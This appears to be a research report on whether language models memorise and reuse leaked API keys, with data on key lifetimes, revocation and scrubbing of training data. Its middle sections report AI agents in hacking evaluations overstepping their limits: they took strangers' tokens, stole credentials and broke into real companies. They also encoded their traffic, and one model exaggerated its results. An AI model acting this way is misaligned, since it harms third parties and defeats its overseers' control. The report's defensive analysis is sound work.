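GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. According to its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and more than 64 percent still worked a year later. Many of the owners had probably received a warning, because GitGuardian emails the author of a public commit when it finds a secret in it.

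If 64 percent of keys still work after four years, and the same proportion of working keys is lost each year, then 80 percent still work after two years, because 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. At that rate, if an agent used a language model two years after the crawl that supplied its training data, 80 percent of the keys that were live at the crawl would still work.

Keys probably don't stop working at a steady rate. Some owners notice their mistake and cancel the key at once, so the remaining keys increasingly belong to people who have not noticed or no longer care. Demir and colleagues report a drop of about 10 percent in the first month after exposure, where the steady rate would give about 1 percent. An initial loss of 10 percent, followed by 8 percent of the remainder each year, would leave 70 percent after three years and 64 percent after four, close to both of GitGuardian's results. It would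 leave 76 percent after two years, but a key that had already survived the early cancellations when the crawler found it would have about an 85 percent chance of lasting two more years. The estimate of 80 percent is therefore reasonable as an average, although it is of little use for predicting whether a particular key still works.

The share of leaked secrets that still work varies too much between services to give a single rate, and an issuer can end a whole class of access in a day. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that Google planned to reject all standard keys for Gemini by September. After such a change, a Maps key in an old corpus might still load a map, but it would no longer give access to the owner's files through Gemini.

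AWS keys seem to last longer than GitGuardian's average. Truffle Security tested 10,616 keys that had worked when its scanners first found them, at some point in the previous four years, and 88 percent still worked. Among the working keys whose creation date the company could read, the median age was five years, though a key may have leaked long after its owner created it.

The independent evidence also suggests that keys stay exposed for a long time, though it is harder to interpret. Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been visible on websites for an average of 12 months, with longer exposures for Slack and the link-shortening service Bitly than for cloud services. They searched older crawls for keys that worked in September 2025. Their sample therefore leaves out keys that had stopped working by then, and the average does not show how long a newly leaked key will keep working.

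Owners have practical reasons not to cancel a leaked key. GitGuardian points out that a company may have copied the same key into its build systems, several repositories and its suppliers' tools. Cancelling it could break any of them, so doing nothing can look safer. The owner of a forgotten account with a three-cent bill has even less reason to act.

### How quickly others find leaked keys

Researchers measure how soon strangers find a leaked key by publishing decoys that report any attempt to use them. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the results of one such test by Cybenari. The times below are the fastest in each place, so most decoys there may have gone longer before anyone tried them.

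| Where the decoy was | Fastest access |
|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript packages) | under 60 seconds |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin (text pastes) | 50 minutes |
| Web server | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | 6.9 days |

*What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) reports a similar gap between code and web pages. Strangers tested Pack's GitHub decoy within minutes, while the one he hid in a shopping website's source lasted three days before anyone tested it. He used very few decoys, and nearly all the GitHub attempts came from a single company, which may have been doing security research.

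Someone who tests a leaked key may not go on to abuse it. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which a company developing a monitoring product put decoy AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times but looked around the account in only five of those cases. One operation accounted for 126 of the uses and only checked repeatedly that its keys still worked. Some checks came after the repositories were private again.

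When abuse happens, it can be just as fast. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes an earlier experiment in which attackers began exploiting a decoy almost at once. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) reports a case in which someone used a leaked AWS key to start 140 rented machines, leaving the owner with a $6,000 bill overnight.

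Ordinary scanning finds a leaked secret within minutes on GitHub and within days on a website. A secret takes months at least to become available through a language model, because developers have to collect, filter and train on the data before releasing the model. If an agent recalls a working key that was once on GitHub, other people have very probably had a copy for a long time.

Leaked keys can be found quickly and still work long afterward, because a thief who tests a key and stores it for later gives the owner little reason to notice, and many keys open accounts that nobody wants to rob. The decoy experiments therefore weaken condition 6 more than condition 4. A recalled key may well work, but it would rarely give an intruder anything beyond what ordinary thieves could already have.

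### Revocation and short-lived secrets

The issuer of a key can cancel it without finding the person who leaked it. GitHub scans public code for the keys of participating companies and reports any it finds to the issuer, which decides what to do. Buildkite, which makes tools for building and testing software, cancels its reported keys automatically. *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024) describes a similar default at Google Cloud for keys that programs use to log in. According to GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets*, GitLab cancels its own leaked access tokens immediately, but for a leaked AWS key it only notifies AWS.

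AWS usually restricts an exposed key without cancelling it. Its quarantine policy blocks certain actions, and AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges without disturbing the customer's existing resources. In Codatus's test, AWS applied the quarantine between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure. Truffle Security found the policy on 12 percent of the active non-root users whose keys it retested, including 112 users that AWS must have flagged at least three years earlier. Those keys still count as live, although they can do less than before.

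The partnerships leave gaps. Issuers are still joining, and GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) announced the addition of the email service Resend in July 2026. The programme also covers only code and discussions on GitHub and public npm packages, so if a key leaks through an ordinary website, somebody has to find it and tell the owner or the issuer.

Website owners are hard to reach. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 warning emails, of which 58 percent bounced, and eventually got a message to 71 percent of the sites they tried. Two weeks later, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the pages, but owners had revoked only 26 percent of the keys that had worked at the start. After about six months, they had revoked 44 percent. Owners revoked more than half of the AWS keys within the first two weeks, compared with one Telegram key and one Bitly key.

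A model that recalls a leaked key could have an advantage over a web search in the rare cases where the owner deleted the key from a page without revoking it. Archived copies of the page reduce that advantage, and some of the keys removed after the warnings later reappeared on the web.

Asking the issuer to revoke a leaked secret is often easier than contacting its owner. Leon went through issuers to get several thousand of the Common Crawl keys revoked, because he doubted that most of the website owners understood how their sites worked and expected spam filters to block a mass mailing. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys for website certificates and heard back from fewer than 10 percent of them, but the authorities that had issued the certificates then revoked them all.

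A secret that expires by itself needs no such campaign. Google Cloud gives its service accounts' access tokens a default lifetime of up to 60 minutes, which customers can extend to 12 hours. Such a token would expire long before anyone could train a model on it, but thieves are quick enough to use it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* reports a security vendor's finding that attackers compromised decoy secrets just as often when the company replaced them every hour and leaked the replacements.

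Replacing secrets regularly protects better against a model's recall than against live scanning. If a company changed a key every 90 days, thieves would still have plenty of time to steal it, but the version in a training corpus would usually have stopped working before the model's release. A company that uses short-lived tokens also needs to protect whatever creates them. Google Cloud warns that an organisation responding to a theft has to deal with both the tokens and the permanent key files. A leaked key file can be used to create new tokens until someone cancels it.

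## Where AI agents have got their credentials so far

Public accounts of intrusions by AI agents bear on whether agents will use other people's credentials (condition 5) and whether recall from training data gave them anything they could not get in other ways (condition 6). Agents have used such credentials many times. Investigators traced most to public web pages, systems the agents had already broken into, or weak passwords. They traced none to a model's training data, but left the origin of a few unexplained.

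The fullest accounts come from two developers that investigated their own models. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by its Claude models at three organisations. In both cases the models were taking tests of hacking skill and attacked real systems to pass.

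Agents found some of the credentials on public pages, which this report counts as search, and took others from private systems after breaking in, which it counts as theft. A secret that has never left a private system cannot be in a corpus copied from the public web, so no model could have recalled it from one.

| Agents | Where the credential came from | What it opened | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
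| OpenAI, 13 May | A publicly exposed Hugging Face token | A user's account, to look for a missing file | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 26 May | Six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens | User accounts, to create a repository and web relays | Search |
| OpenAI, 9 July | A public archive of text pastes | A storage account at another company | Search |
| OpenAI, 10 July | A public dataset on Hugging Face | User accounts with permission to upload | Search |
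| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own servers | Cloud storage, internal network, private code, staff messaging | Theft |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's malware scanner | More of that company's systems | Theft |
| Unreleased Claude model | An exposed debug page | A company's web application | Search |
| Claude (model not stated) | Weak passwords | Systems at one or more of the three organisations | Probably guessing |

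### Credentials that anyone could find

OpenAI's agents were using strangers' Hugging Face tokens two months before the intrusion. On 13 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed. It searched the web, decided the task might have come from Hugging Face, and used somebody else's token to look for the file there. OpenAI describes the token as "already publicly exposed" but does not explain how the agent got it.

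On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay, a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched web pages for the agents. They first used it to run a Google search for a file they wanted. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these events to the July intrusion.

According to the list of events at the end of OpenAI's report, agents found an exposed credential in a public archive of text pastes at 18:14 UTC on 9 July. The credential was for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents made their first upload with it 45 minutes later. Over the next four days they used the account to store attack files and further credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports the same origin from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, and adds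 that the agents checked the credential and then told one another where to find it. Another sentence in OpenAI's report states that the agents "already possessed" the credential by 9 July, which on its own could mean that they recalled it from training data.

The search for Hugging Face logins began on the morning of 9 July, when an agent wanted to read a dataset whose owner restricted access. The dataset held another model's attempts at a similar test. The agent thought of asking the other agents for a login, through a message board they had improvised, or looking in its own computing environment, which might contain a token. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the search from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR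 and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

Nearly 26 hours later, another agent found working tokens and posted them to the board. OpenAI says there were 14, all in one public Hugging Face dataset. It also says the agent confirmed that the tokens' accounts could write to the platform. Both sources describe a search, but Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials.

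The tokens opened ordinary user accounts. To get into Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents also had to exploit flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets.

The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to a 28 July update from OpenAI (2026). They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. They had also entered a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not list where each of these credentials had been exposed.

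In one of the Claude incidents, an unreleased model could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets. One had an exposed debug page, which shows technical details meant for a program's developers, and the model read credentials there. According to Anthropic, the model later realised that the target belonged to a real company and stopped.

### A dataset as a place to search

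Datasets on Hugging Face are often training data, so the 14 tokens may well be in some model's pretraining corpus. The agent didn't need a model trained on them, because it could read the dataset directly. Any agent with internet access can do the same, so all the live credentials that Ayrey counted in public Hugging Face datasets were available to an agent that searched in the right place.

Ayrey's count is stronger evidence of what agents can find than of what models can recall. A dataset gives the exact characters of a key and often the surrounding code or text, which can help an agent work out what the key opens. A model may get characters wrong, and its output mixes real keys with invented ones. An agent that could search the dataset would have little reason to rely on its model's memory.

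### Credentials taken from inside private systems

The agents stole their most powerful credentials. On 11 July they made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its settings, which included credentials for the company's production systems (which run the live service). They then used each set of stolen credentials to get more.

A credential for Hugging Face's cluster management tool let the agents list about 54 clusters, or groups of servers, and gave them administrator-level access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes much of this access to a configuration error that put a shared account in the most privileged group. A stolen key for the company's private network let the agents reach 181 devices. Another stolen key gave them access to its source code, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private repositories. They also took tokens for the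 staff messaging system, database credentials and dozens of API keys for outside services.

Despite this access, the only customer assets the agents reached were solutions to two hacking tests, stored in five datasets, according to a Hugging Face finding quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The agents made some credentials themselves. Hugging Face's systems issue temporary access tokens and sign them with a secret key so that other systems can recognise them as genuine. After stealing signing keys, the agents could issue valid tokens, and they used one to download a private 731-megabyte file. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model searched their surroundings and found signing-key material that earlier agents had stolen and left on OpenAI's package server, in an area that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used it to make themselves administrators of that server.

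Claude Mythos 5 stole credentials from a company it had not known about. It published a malicious software package to the public package registry, which it mistook for part of a simulation, and 15 real systems ran the package. One was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted application and infrastructure credentials from another company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

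According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the count of Claude incidents later rose to four, spread over seven test runs. The additional model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Theft matters for condition 6 because the stolen credentials were unlikely to be in a public corpus, so even a model with perfect recall of the public web would probably have had to steal them. Hugging Face had no reason to publish its signing keys or its network key.

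Both sets of incidents also meet condition 5. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards on the models its customers use. The Claude models had been through their normal safety training but still used the credentials, in most cases on the assumption that the targets were simulated.

### Weak passwords and missing ones

Anthropic lists weak passwords among the basic techniques its models used, but does not say what the passwords were or how the models chose them. A model could have tried a few common passwords, the default for a product it recognised, or a list already on its machine. In the first two cases the password would have come from the model's weights, so the weak-password logins are the most likely in the record to involve unreported recall. However, the model would probably have recalled something widely known, and a standard password list would have worked as well.

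The agents did not always need a password. Anthropic's other example of a basic technique is the unauthenticated endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests without checking who sent them. OpenAI's agents also used one. A customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running a hacking test there, and the agents took over the customer's program and launched much of the Hugging Face attack from it. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*).

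Accounts differ on whether this program required authentication. OpenAI says it did not, but its timeline shows agents sharing an API key for the same hacking test, along with instructions for breaking in, early on 9 July. Willison says the program had a weak API key. An agent may have guessed the key if it was weak, but OpenAI does not say where the key came from. The key may not have mattered much if the program let everyone in.

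### Credentials that did not work

People have also used agents for deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Full report* (2025) describes an espionage campaign in which Claude helped intruders get into large technology companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work.

A failed credential of this kind could be an invention, a real secret that had expired, a string that the model had misread as a password, or even an old key recalled from training. Anthropic's description doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so the failures are not evidence of recall. They do show a practical problem for an intruder who relies on a model's memory, because a recalled key, unlike one found in a file, has no source to check it against.

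### Whether anyone looked for recall

These accounts do not mention recall, but this is weaker evidence against it because the investigators were not looking for it. Wijk and colleagues investigated seven questions, about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, their collaboration and the influence of the test. None was specifically about where the credentials came from. Almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later, so those records could not have explained the origin of the token used on 13 May.

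OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing, but it was looking for misbehaviour such as cheating and unauthorised communication. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. If Claude had tried a memorised key on a simulated company, the login would have failed and Anthropic would have had no reason to flag the attempt.

The victims are worse placed to tell where the credentials came from, because their logs show only that somebody presented a valid token. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described the theft of cloud and cluster credentials but did not say where the agents had got their user tokens. Its investigators had trouble even listing the secrets involved, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators found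 after decoding the traffic.

A developer can do better, because it has both the agent's record and the model's training data. OpenAI could find where the 13 May token first appears in the record and check whether the agent had already read it in a search result or a file. If it had not, OpenAI could look for the token in the pretraining corpus. A match would be strong evidence of recall if the record was complete. It may not be, since Wijk and colleagues found small gaps in most of the records from July. Until someone checks, search is the more likely explanation, because the agent had internet access and had just been searching the web.

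The July events are a rough natural test of whether the model can recall leaked tokens from its training data. For almost 26 hours, agents that could already reach the internet sought a Hugging Face login. More than 50 of them had joined the message board before the first request for a login. Hugging Face tokens leak often, so if the model could easily recall a working one, one might expect an agent to have produced it in that time. In the published accounts, no agent did, and the agents got in only after one of them found tokens in a dataset.

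This is modest evidence that agents do not easily recall credentials from their training data. The agents may never have tried to remember a token, and a summary of 1,300 very long records might leave out a failed attempt. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published, the agent that started the search did not consider its own memory. The extraction studies found that a model may produce a memorized key only when it sees the right piece of code, and these tasks may not have included that code.

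### When recall could still matter

All the agents in these incidents had internet access when they used their credentials, which made search easy. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about settings where search is difficult, which is where recall would be most useful.

One advantage of recall is that it involves no network traffic. An agent that searches for exposed tokens has to send queries and download files, and a defender who notices can stop it before it has a credential. With recall, the first detectable request might be the login itself. This would not have changed much at OpenAI, where staff saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet use in May but did not connect their models with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. The advantage will matter more as monitoring improves. OpenAI now has software that monitors its agents' reasoning, and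 says this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Such software could also detect a recalled key, because the agent has to write the key out to use it. But staff would get less warning, and the software would have to detect that the key was not in anything the agent had been given or had found.

Recall also works without the internet, though only against systems on the agent's own network. Companies often cut sensitive networks off from the internet but let the machines inside reach one another. An agent on such a network could not look up a router's default password, but it might remember it. This is probably the most realistic use of recall in a break-in, but it does not depend on leaked secrets, and an intruder could give the agent a password list in advance instead.

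A leaked secret is useful on a closed network only if someone has published a credential for an internal system and the model has retained it along with some clue to where it belongs. Training a model on a company's private code would make this more likely, because internal repositories contain many more secrets than public ones. No published incident has involved a model trained this way. In June, OpenAI's agents, confined to their test network, started with a shared credential that OpenAI had given them and exploited a software flaw to make themselves administrators of the package server.

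Large groups of agents could make up for poor recall. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a particular live key while working. Among 1,200 agents, about the number that used the message board, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or roughly 70 percent. That agent could then pass the key to all the others, as the finder of the 14 tokens did. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often working agents output memorised keys. A large group would also produce many more invented keys, and trying them all would cause a burst of failed logins.

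The strongest argument for recall is that it could supply secrets that have disappeared from the web but still work, such as a password in a deleted text paste. The Organization 1 credential had been in a paste, but someone had archived the pastes, and the agents found it in the archive. Recall would have helped only if the archive had disappeared too, and a model is unlikely to have memorised a secret with so few copies.

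## Removing secrets from training data

Removing secrets from training data works even for a password that is no longer on the web but still opens an account, and the developer does not have to find the owner. Before training, a developer can drop files that contain secrets, replace the secrets with placeholders, or remove duplicates. Other methods limit what a model learns during training or make it forget afterwards.

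### Dropping files

The simplest method is to delete every sample in which a scanner finds a secret. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool that does this for data used in the later stages of training. By default, the tool does not search for words such as "key" and "secret", because that would also reject ordinary prose.

Dropping every file flagged for a secret leaves no fragment of the secret behind, but each false alarm removes a whole file. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a common scanner over the 5.3 million Python files in CodeParrot's training set. It flagged about 18 percent of them for keys, email addresses or other sensitive strings. Live credentials are far rarer. Truffle Security found 543,699 of them in The Stack v3, which has 58 billion files. Even if each credential appeared in ten files, dropping those files would remove only about one file in 10,000.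 But to drop only files with live credentials, a developer would have to test every candidate with the service that issued it.

The software behind *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial code, replaces the secrets it detects in a repository's current files and throughout its history, then checks again. If it still finds a secret, it withholds the repository until someone has investigated.

### Replacing secrets with placeholders

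Replacing a secret with a placeholder preserves the surrounding code and shows the model that a key belongs there. BigCode, an open research project that builds code models, documented an early large-scale attempt to do this. *SantaCoder* (2023) explains that the first version covered keys but left passwords for later. BigCode also switched off keyword detection because it kept flagging the word "password" instead of actual secrets.

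For its next model, StarCoder, BigCode paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label secrets and personal data in 12,000 code samples. It trained a small detection model on the labels and replaced each key or password the model found with a tag. *StarCoder* (2023) reports the detection results on a test set with 118 keys and 148 passwords.

| Detector | Secrets found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
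| Patterns, for keys | 49% | 4% |
| Trained model, for keys | 81% | 62% |
| Trained model, for passwords | 96% | 71% |

For keys alone, the detector's score on F1, a measure that combines the two columns above, was about 70 percent. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports a score of 90 percent and training on 22,950 secrets, but only 308 of those were keys. Most were names, email addresses and other personal data.

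Scanning the training data took 800 hours of GPU time, only about a quarter of one percent of the 320,256 hours BigCode used to train the base model.

The filter was weaker on prose. GitHub issues, the discussion threads attached to projects, supplied about 7 percent of StarCoder's data. BigCode used patterns to find keys in issues and used the trained detector only to find names, so it did not remove passwords there. Patterns also match many strings in issues that are not secrets. *IssueGuard* (2026) reports that only 5,881 of 54,148 matches were true secrets. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a broader filter for the next model that removed passwords from issues but still not from software documentation.

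Despite this filter, Nie and colleagues obtained keys from StarCoder2-15B, and in a preliminary study they verified 311 of its outputs as real. Of these, 100 were Google API keys, but another 100 were Stripe test keys and the rest were identifiers that do not grant access on their own. The filter therefore missed some keys, but there was no unfiltered version of the model to compare, so how many it removed is unknown.

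Repetition makes it harder to remove a key completely. If a detector has an 81 percent chance of catching each copy and its errors are independent, it will catch all ten copies of a key only about 12 percent of the time (0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12). Assuming independence is too pessimistic for identical strings, but the keys with the most copies are still the most likely to remain in the data, and models memorise those best. A developer can reduce the problem by deleting every copy of a string once the detector has caught one.

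Newer detectors miss fewer keys in code. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI has released for anyone to use. On a public test set of code, it found 96.5 percent of the text belonging to secrets, and 75 percent of the text it flagged was correct. It did much worse on short, artificial examples of everyday writing, where it found 71 percent of secrets when the words before them explained what they were, 42 percent when the explanation came afterwards, and 36 percent when there was none. The filter would therefore often miss a password posted in a forum without explanation.

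The model card recommends the detector for preparing training data, among other uses. It does not report how many secrets remain in OpenAI's pretraining corpora.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so removing duplicates can protect secrets that no scanner recognises. BigCode removed near-identical code files from StarCoder's training data. It did not deduplicate commits, because it lacked time, or issues, because it expected few duplicates there. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls aggressive deduplication highly effective but not a complete solution, even when combined with scrubbing.

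This kind of deduplication compares whole files, so it misses copies of a key that appear in different files. The Walk Score key that Leon found 57,029 times would remain in pages that differed enough from each other. Deduplication also normally keeps one copy of each file, so a secret becomes harder to memorise but stays in the data.

Rabin and colleagues studied the Allen Institute's switch to StarCoder's cleaned code, which combined deduplication with scrubbing and left 65 percent fewer snippets with apparent keys in the institute's Dolma corpus. In ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, 0.54 percent of prompts led to a disclosure within ten tries with the older OLMo model, compared with 0.1 percent with the newer one. None of those disclosures was a key. But when each model had to restore masked strings from its own training code, the newer one succeeded within ten tries 2.41 percent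 of the time, a rate 29 percent higher than the older model's.

Part of the increase came from phone numbers. StarCoder's filter did not target them, and the new code contained 69 percent more of them. But the newer model also disclosed keys at a higher rate under the most effective type of prompt. Rabin and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of secrets in a corpus is not enough to reduce exposure.

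The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two models differed in other ways, and only a few dozen extractions succeeded. The percentages also describe only the strings still in each corpus, and the new corpus had far fewer keys. If the 29 percent increase applied to keys, an attacker who tried to extract every key would still recover less than half as many as before, because 0.35 × 1.29 ≈ 0.45.

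### Limiting what training can teach

A developer can also leave a secret in the text but prevent the model from learning to predict it. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) did this with a second model, a reference model that had not seen the private data. The reference model assigns a probability p to each token, and the software averages −log p over short stretches of text. A random key usually gets a high average because the reference model could not predict it. The training software ignores the main model's errors on stretches with a high average, so the main model reads the key as context but is not adjusted to predict it.

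The researchers tested the method on 100 invented private values, including account numbers and recovery credentials. They put each value in 100 chats about code and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the chats. An attacker who had roughly the first three-quarters of a value then had 128 tries to guess the rest. Without masking, the attacker approximately recovered 66.3 percent of the values. The strongest masking cut this to 2.3 percent. For recovery credentials, the rate fell from 74.7 percent to zero. The fine-tuned model still performed well on the coding tasks tested. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did little to prevent extraction in the same experiment.

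Chu and colleagues argued against using surprise to find secrets in code, because programmers invent unusual variable names and keys often follow predictable formats. Tyagi and colleagues found that this problem mattered less than expected during training, because a model loses little by not learning some harmless text. But when they used surprise to delete secrets from a dataset, the method flagged too much ordinary code and did worse than the best specialised detectors.

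The method may also miss widely copied keys that have leaked onto the public web, because a reference model trained on web text may already have memorised them and would therefore predict them easily. Tyagi and colleagues designed the method for data that the reference model has never seen, which makes it better suited to a company's internal code. In pretraining, they tested it only on a model with 124 million parameters, where extraction fell from 97 to 2 percent.

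Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model, and the limit is proven mathematically rather than measured by testing. The training software typically caps how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise. Adding one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. A key that appears in k records can therefore become at most e^(kε) times more likely to appear in the model's output than if those records were left out.

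A random 190-bit key has a 2⁻¹⁹⁰ chance of appearing by luck. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, 100 copies in the training data would raise that chance to at most about 2⁻⁴⁶, which is still negligible. For a password with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by luck, the guarantee becomes meaningless at 14 copies. These figures are optimistic, because developers commonly use a weaker form of the guarantee that allows a small chance of failure.

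Differential privacy adds noise during training, which hides rare keys but also hides rare, useful information. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that this loss makes a model significantly less useful. Differential privacy also cannot repair an existing model without full retraining, which they say takes 900 to 1,800 days of GPU time.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning avoids that retraining by changing the finished model. The method developed by Chu and colleagues reverses ordinary training on the secret, making its tokens less likely instead of more likely. At the same time, it continues ordinary training on the code around the secret and keeps the model's predictions on other code close to what they were.

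Researchers tested five models on sensitive strings, such as keys and email addresses, for which each model correctly predicted at least 90 percent of the tokens before unlearning. The models unlearned 32 samples at a time. The table compares the results with those of an older method that unlearns the whole sample, including the harmless code. Coding ability is the model's average score on a standard set of programming tasks, relative to its score before unlearning.

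| Model | Reduction in memorisation | Coding ability kept | Coding ability kept, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 90.8% | 102.1% | 64.1% |
| CodeParrot | 92.0% | 89.0% | 55.4% |
| CodeGen-350M | 83.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| CodeGen-2B | 86.1% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 93.9% | 99.99% | 71.4% |

The paper's introduction reports that Qwen2.5-Coder kept 99.00 percent of its coding ability, but the table lists 99.99 percent, which the individual scores support. When CodeParrot unlearned only API and SSH keys (SSH keys are used to log in to servers), its coding score rose slightly. The researchers suggest that random keys distract a model from more useful patterns, but with 32 samples the rise could be chance.

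The method works on small batches but has not been shown to work on a whole corpus. CodeParrot's coding ability held up when it unlearned 128 samples but fell noticeably at 256. Time is less of an obstacle, because a large developer could easily divide the work among many GPUs. Unlearning took about 47 seconds of GPU time per sample on Qwen2.5-Coder, so 543,699 samples would take roughly 295 days on one GPU.

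Unlearning also requires a list of what to forget. Chu and colleagues built their list with a scanner, so any password the scanner missed would stay in the model. They then checked for memorisation by looking at the model's most likely predictions, which can miss strings that the model produces only after repeated tries. They also did not test whether further training would bring the secrets back, which matters if other people can train the model.

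*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) suppresses chosen code while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. The study covered copied code rather than secrets, but a company could in principle use a similar method on a chatbot it hosts. The method would offer little protection for a model whose weights are published, because anyone could run the model without it.

### The case for scrubbing

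The case for scrubbing is strongest for these open-weight models. People who download the weights can remove a model's refusals with further training and run it without monitoring, but they cannot recover a key it never learned. They could teach it the key by training it on the unscrubbed data, but then they would already have the key. Judging by BigCode's figures, scrubbing probably takes few resources compared with training.

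Scrubbing training data doesn't remove secrets from models that are already public. Even after a developer improves its filter for the next release, people can keep using the old weights, and any secrets in them remain usable until they are revoked.

Removing secrets from training data also leaves the original copies on the web. OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, so scrubbing the agents' training data would not have stopped them. Scrubbing therefore helps most with secrets that are no longer easy to find. Many of these may be passwords from deleted pastes and forum posts, the kind of text on which detectors do worst.

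False alarms are easier to manage. In StarCoder's test, 38 percent of the strings flagged as keys were not keys, and replacing a harmless value can break a program or teach a model something wrong. To limit the damage, CIDR replaces values in code files only within comments and quoted text, which leaves the program's structure intact. Surprise masking does not change the text. Developers can therefore accept a fair number of false alarms in training data, where losing an occasional value matters less than in a working program.

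### Removing hacking knowledge instead

Scrubbing secrets from training data does not make a model worse at hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026, because of fears about AI-powered attacks. To do this, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training corpus and from the model's simulated practice tasks, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026).

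Moonshot tested internally how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The filtered model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. The filtering thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model remained good at hacking. According to Moonshot, it was still better at such attacks than the previous Kimi model.

The filtering may have come too late in training to have a larger effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later stages would not have erased what the base model had already learned. General programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, also helps a model find flaws.

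Filtering out hacking material and filtering out secrets remove different text. A filter for hacking material would probably keep a shop's web page with a Mailchimp key in its source. A filter for secrets would remove the key but keep a tutorial on breaking into servers. A model without memorised keys could still steal credentials, as OpenAI's agents did from Hugging Face, so reducing hacking skill does more to prevent theft. But reducing that skill also makes the model less useful for defence, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software.

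### What workplace chats might teach

Even if a filter removed every credential, the remaining text might help an intruder. Some chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations unless users opt out, and employees may use personal accounts for work. The people who pasted live API keys into the chats studied in *WildCode Revisited* also had to describe the code they wanted help with. Similar conversations could reveal which tools a company uses, who approves requests and where staff take shortcuts. A model trained on chats from many companies might learn the common weaknesses of a particular type of organisation and use them to choose targets or guess passwords.

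No published study appears to have tested this conjecture, but there is some evidence that models can learn habits that privacy filters miss. Tyagi and colleagues created ten imaginary programmers, each with a harmless quirk such as adding unnecessary parentheses. A model fine-tuned on their code reproduced the quirks in 24 percent of test tasks, and surprise masking cut this to 1.3 percent. However, copying a programmer's style is much easier than inferring how an unfamiliar company protects its systems.

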